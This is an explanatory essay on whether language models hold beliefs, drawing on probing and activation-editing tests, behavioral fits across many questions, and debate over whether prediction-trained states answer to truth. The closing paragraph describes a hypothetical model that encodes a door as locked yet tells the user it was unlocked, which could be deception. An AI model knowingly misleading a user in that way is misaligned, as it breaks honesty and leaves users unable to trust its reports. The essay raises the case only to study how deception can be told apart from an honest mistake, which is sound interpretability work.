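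The two questions about the apple make a better test together than either does alone. Answering "Can you take the apple?" requires a further step, because nobody can take an apple from an empty box. But both answers change from "yes" to "no", so an edit that only made "no" more likely would pass. The experimenter should add "Is the box empty?", where the answer should change from "no" to "yes". In the closest existing evidence, REMEDI's edits to common nouns had some of the right consequences and some wrong ones.

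### Conditions for representation

One can ask whether a state represents anything before asking whether it is a belief. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets out three conditions for an activation to represent a property. The activation must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activation to misrepresent the property. The last condition matters for belief because beliefs can be false.

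A successful probe establishes the information condition. For use, Harding describes an intervention called *ablate*, which has to do two things:

- It makes probes for the property less certain.
- It leaves the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged.

If the model's output gets worse after the edit, the model was using the information. Nobody knows how the later layers decode the property, so Harding treats a set of simple, successful probes, rather than just one, as stand-ins for those layers and requires the edit to work on all of them.

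To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter moves the probes' predictions toward the true value and again leaves other properties alone. Harding calls this a *correct* intervention. If the output improves, the original activation misrepresented the property. Her example is a model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the encoded part of speech to "noun" should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

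The same test would work for a box. Suppose a character in a text takes the apple out of the box, but the model still answers "apple" when asked what the box contains, and probes give a 90% probability that the apple is still inside. If an edit that lowers this probability to 10% makes the model answer "nothing", its mistake came from a false state. If no probe can decode the contents of boxes in any text, the model has no representation that could be wrong, and its mistake needs another explanation.

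Harding also points out that activation patching assumes that the model represented the source text correctly and that the source and target runs represent everything else alike. Otherwise, copying an activation from the source run inserts the wrong state or changes something else as well. For example, if the model wrongly encoded an empty box as full, an experimenter who meant to insert "empty" inserts "full" instead. Using only source texts about which the model answers questions correctly makes this error less likely.

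Yetman gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for representation, without claiming that each is necessary. They are easiest to see with a map of Toronto:

- **Information:** the map carries information about the streets.
- **Exploitability:** its owner can navigate by it, and not just soak up spilled milk with it.
- **Behavior:** navigating by it lets the owner find the way reliably, even when conditions change a little.
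- **Role:** the map is part of the mechanism that produces this behavior.

Probes provide evidence about whether a model's internal states carry information that the model could use. Interventions provide evidence about whether that information affects the model's behavior and what role it plays. The behavior that changes has to be related to what the information is about. For example, if removing information about parts of speech only made a model worse at telling dogs from horses, the model would not be using it as information about parts of speech. An intervention that doesn't change behavior is harder to interpret, because a second copy of the information can hide the effect.

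Yetman disagrees with Harding about misrepresentation, which Harding includes because it is supposed to explain failure. Someone with a perfect map can still get lost by holding the compass backwards, and someone whose map is right only about the highways can still find their way on the highways. Success and failure therefore depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy. This is a good reason not to infer a false state from a mistake alone, but Harding's test doesn't rely on that inference because it changes the state and checks whether the mistake disappears.

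Harding and Yetman also disagree about the range of tasks a representation should help explain. Harding's conditions apply to one task at a time, whereas Yetman argues that a map should help explain trips between any two points in the city. Yetman's position seems closer to the ordinary use of "belief", since a belief that the door is locked should affect what someone says about the door, whether they look for a key and which way they walk. But most interventions test a single question, and a model may use a copy of some information for one question but not for another. A successful edit on one task is therefore only a first step toward a claim of belief. Yetman takes no position on whether any of a model's representations are beliefs.

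### Belief as a pattern of behavior

All of this assumes that beliefs are internal states. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews theories of belief that require increasing amounts of internal structure, and the least demanding ones reject this assumption. According to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's formulation of *dispositionalism*, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. For an agent that wants an apple, believing that the apple is in Box 2 consists in being disposed to open Box 2 to get it. According to *interpretationism*, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

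On either account, a failed edit doesn't refute a claim of belief. If a model answers every question about Box 2 as though it were empty, it believes that the box is empty, even if nobody can find a place in the model where changing one state changes those answers. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations, but they look inside models because they consider the behavioral evidence too limited. For example, an experimenter can't test a model's beliefs by offering it real money on a bet, as they could with a person, because the model can't collect any winnings.

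Newer work suggests that we can learn more from behavior than some earlier researchers expected. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three domains. The domain most like entity tracking is Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who has the hidden role of werewolf. The model read a game from one player's point of view, then estimated the probability that another player was the werewolf, decided whether to vote that player out, and accepted or declined bets at various odds.

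If the model acts as though it has one belief about that player, a single number z between 0 and 1 should predict all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder used the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β ln(z / (1 − z))

where p is the probability of "yes", and α and β are fitted separately for each decision. Because β is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, while weaker models were much less predictable. The simple formula is essential, because one number could encode any behavior if the mapping from it to the answers were flexible enough. Unrestricted maps cause the same problem in searches for internal variables.

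Inferred beliefs also differed between runs of the same model. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, about half the variation in the probabilities the models then reported depended on which reasoning came before. Such a belief may be better attributed to a model together with a particular text than to the model in general. This fits entity states, since a model has no information about what is in Box 2 until it is given a text about it.

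Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state. Interventions can still help an interpretationist by revealing where a behavioral description will fail. An interpretationist might conclude from ordinary boxes texts that CodeLlama-13B keeps track of which box each object has left. The edits to its remove tags suggested otherwise, which led researchers to test the model on the texts with two coins, where it often makes mistakes.

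Feng and Steinhardt say, as shorthand, that a model "believes" any text that its answers fit. This definition is also purely behavioral, so any edit that makes the answers fit a different text changes what the model believes. The tag swaps are evidence about how models retrieve attributes, and citing the word "believes" as a further finding about belief would be a mistake.

A related problem arises when a model assembles a state only after a question is asked. You have probably never considered whether there is a piano in your refrigerator, but you would immediately say that there isn't. Perhaps you believed this all along, or perhaps you were only disposed to form the belief when someone asked. Similarly, a model may encode the fact that the hat went into Box 1 at one sentence and the fact that the pear did at a later one, and combine them only when it reaches the question. A dispositionalist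 can say that the model already believes Box 1 contains both before it combines them. Someone who thinks beliefs are stored states should say that it has two separate beliefs and a disposition to combine them. Experiments can show when the model combines the facts, but not which of these descriptions is right.

### Whether the states answer to truth

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) raise an objection that applies even when every edit succeeds. They grant that models have internal representations but doubt that these are beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but other kinds of representation can be false without being defective. For example, if you are not the head chef of a French restaurant, you make no mistake by imagining that you are, but you do if you believe it.

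A model trained only to predict text has the task of matching its training data. Hofweber and colleagues argue that its internal states are therefore good or bad by how well they help with prediction, not by whether they are true. Suppose the people who wrote the training texts often forgot that a beaker was empty and described pouring from it again. A state that encoded the beaker as full could then help the model predict the next sentence better than a correct one would, so nothing would be wrong with it by the standard of prediction, even though it would be false.

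Hofweber and colleagues allow that other models may have beliefs. Further training can reward truthful answers, a camera can make internal states responsive to the world, and developers can choose training texts because they are true. Each of these can make being true part of the internal states' purpose. On this view, the same successful edit could reveal a belief in Llama-3-70B-Instruct but not in LLaMA-30B, which had no such further training. No edit could detect this difference, because it lies in the purpose of the training, not in the present mechanism.

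In reply to a similar argument, Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a system's training goal doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Natural selection favored humans who left more descendants, and humans came to track the truth along the way. This shows that a model trained on prediction could track the truth too, but Hofweber and colleagues already accept that it might. They claim that tracking the truth is different from having truth as a standard. The comparison with evolution does raise some difficulty for that claim. If the process that shaped a state sets its standard, the standard for human beliefs would seem to be reproductive success, and Hofweber and colleagues would have to explain why it is truth instead.

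### Explaining a wrong move

The distinction between decodable and used states has a practical application when an agent makes a mistake. Suppose a model plays a text game in which its task is to reach the garden. It is in a hall, the garden door is locked, the key is in a drawer, and a note hangs on the door. The model should open the drawer, but it goes to the door. There are at least three possible explanations:

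- **A false state.** The model encodes the door as unlocked and acts on this.
- **A true state that it doesn't use.** The model encodes the door as locked, but its choice doesn't depend on this. It may simply head for whatever place the task mentions.
- **A different goal.** The model encodes the door as locked and can use this information, but it is trying to read the note.

Okcu and colleagues distinguish three causes of failure in their grid world: an agent may misidentify its state, prefer the wrong outcome or act inconsistently with its information. Only the first would be a false belief. A single move can't distinguish these causes, but a probe and two tests can. In one test, the experimenter edits the encoded state of the door to "locked". In the other, the experimenter leaves the activations alone and rewrites the text to put the note in the garden.

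| Explanation | Decoded state of the door | Move after the edit to "locked" | Move when the note is in the garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| False state | Unlocked | Opens the drawer | Goes to the door |
| True state, not used | Locked | Goes to the door | Goes to the door |
| Different goal | Locked | Goes to the door | Opens the drawer |

The edit to "locked" is Harding's test for misrepresentation, and it changes the move only if the encoded state was false. Rewriting the text to move the note makes the locked door an obstacle to either goal, so a model whose goal is to read the note, and which uses what it encodes about the door, will now fetch the key. To confirm this, the experimenter can edit the door's encoded state to "unlocked" while the model processes the new text, which should send the model straight to the door. With the original text, editing that state would not distinguish an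 unused state from a different goal, because a model whose goal is to read the note on the door would act the same whether or not the door was locked.

An unused state is the hardest of the three to classify. It may determine the model's answer to "Is the door locked?" but not its move. One could call such a state a true belief that the model fails to act on, or deny that it is fully a belief. The experiment fits both descriptions equally well, so it is clearer to report which outputs the state affects.

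The probe may also have found the wrong state. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* considers the objection that a probe may detect only one part of a richer representation that governs action. In the game, the probe might decode "locked" at one token while the move depends on another token, where the model encodes the door as unlocked. The mistake would then come from using a false state, though it would look like a failure to use a true one. The paper replies that a model that has an accurate estimate available and doesn't use it has still failed to turn information into good actions, and that the same failure occurs when the model states its estimate in words. This is a fair defense of the claim that the model wastes information, but showing that the model believes one thing and acts against it would require finding the state that governs the move.

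The remedy also depends on which explanation is right. A clearer description of the door might correct a false state, while asking the model to write down whether the door is locked before it chooses might help with an unused state. Neither would help much if the model has a different goal. The explanation also matters if the model later tells the user that the door was unlocked. Smolin and Wilder point out that deception means knowingly misleading someone. The statement is an honest mistake if it came from a false state, but it may be deceptive if the model encoded the door as locked and used this in deciding what to say.
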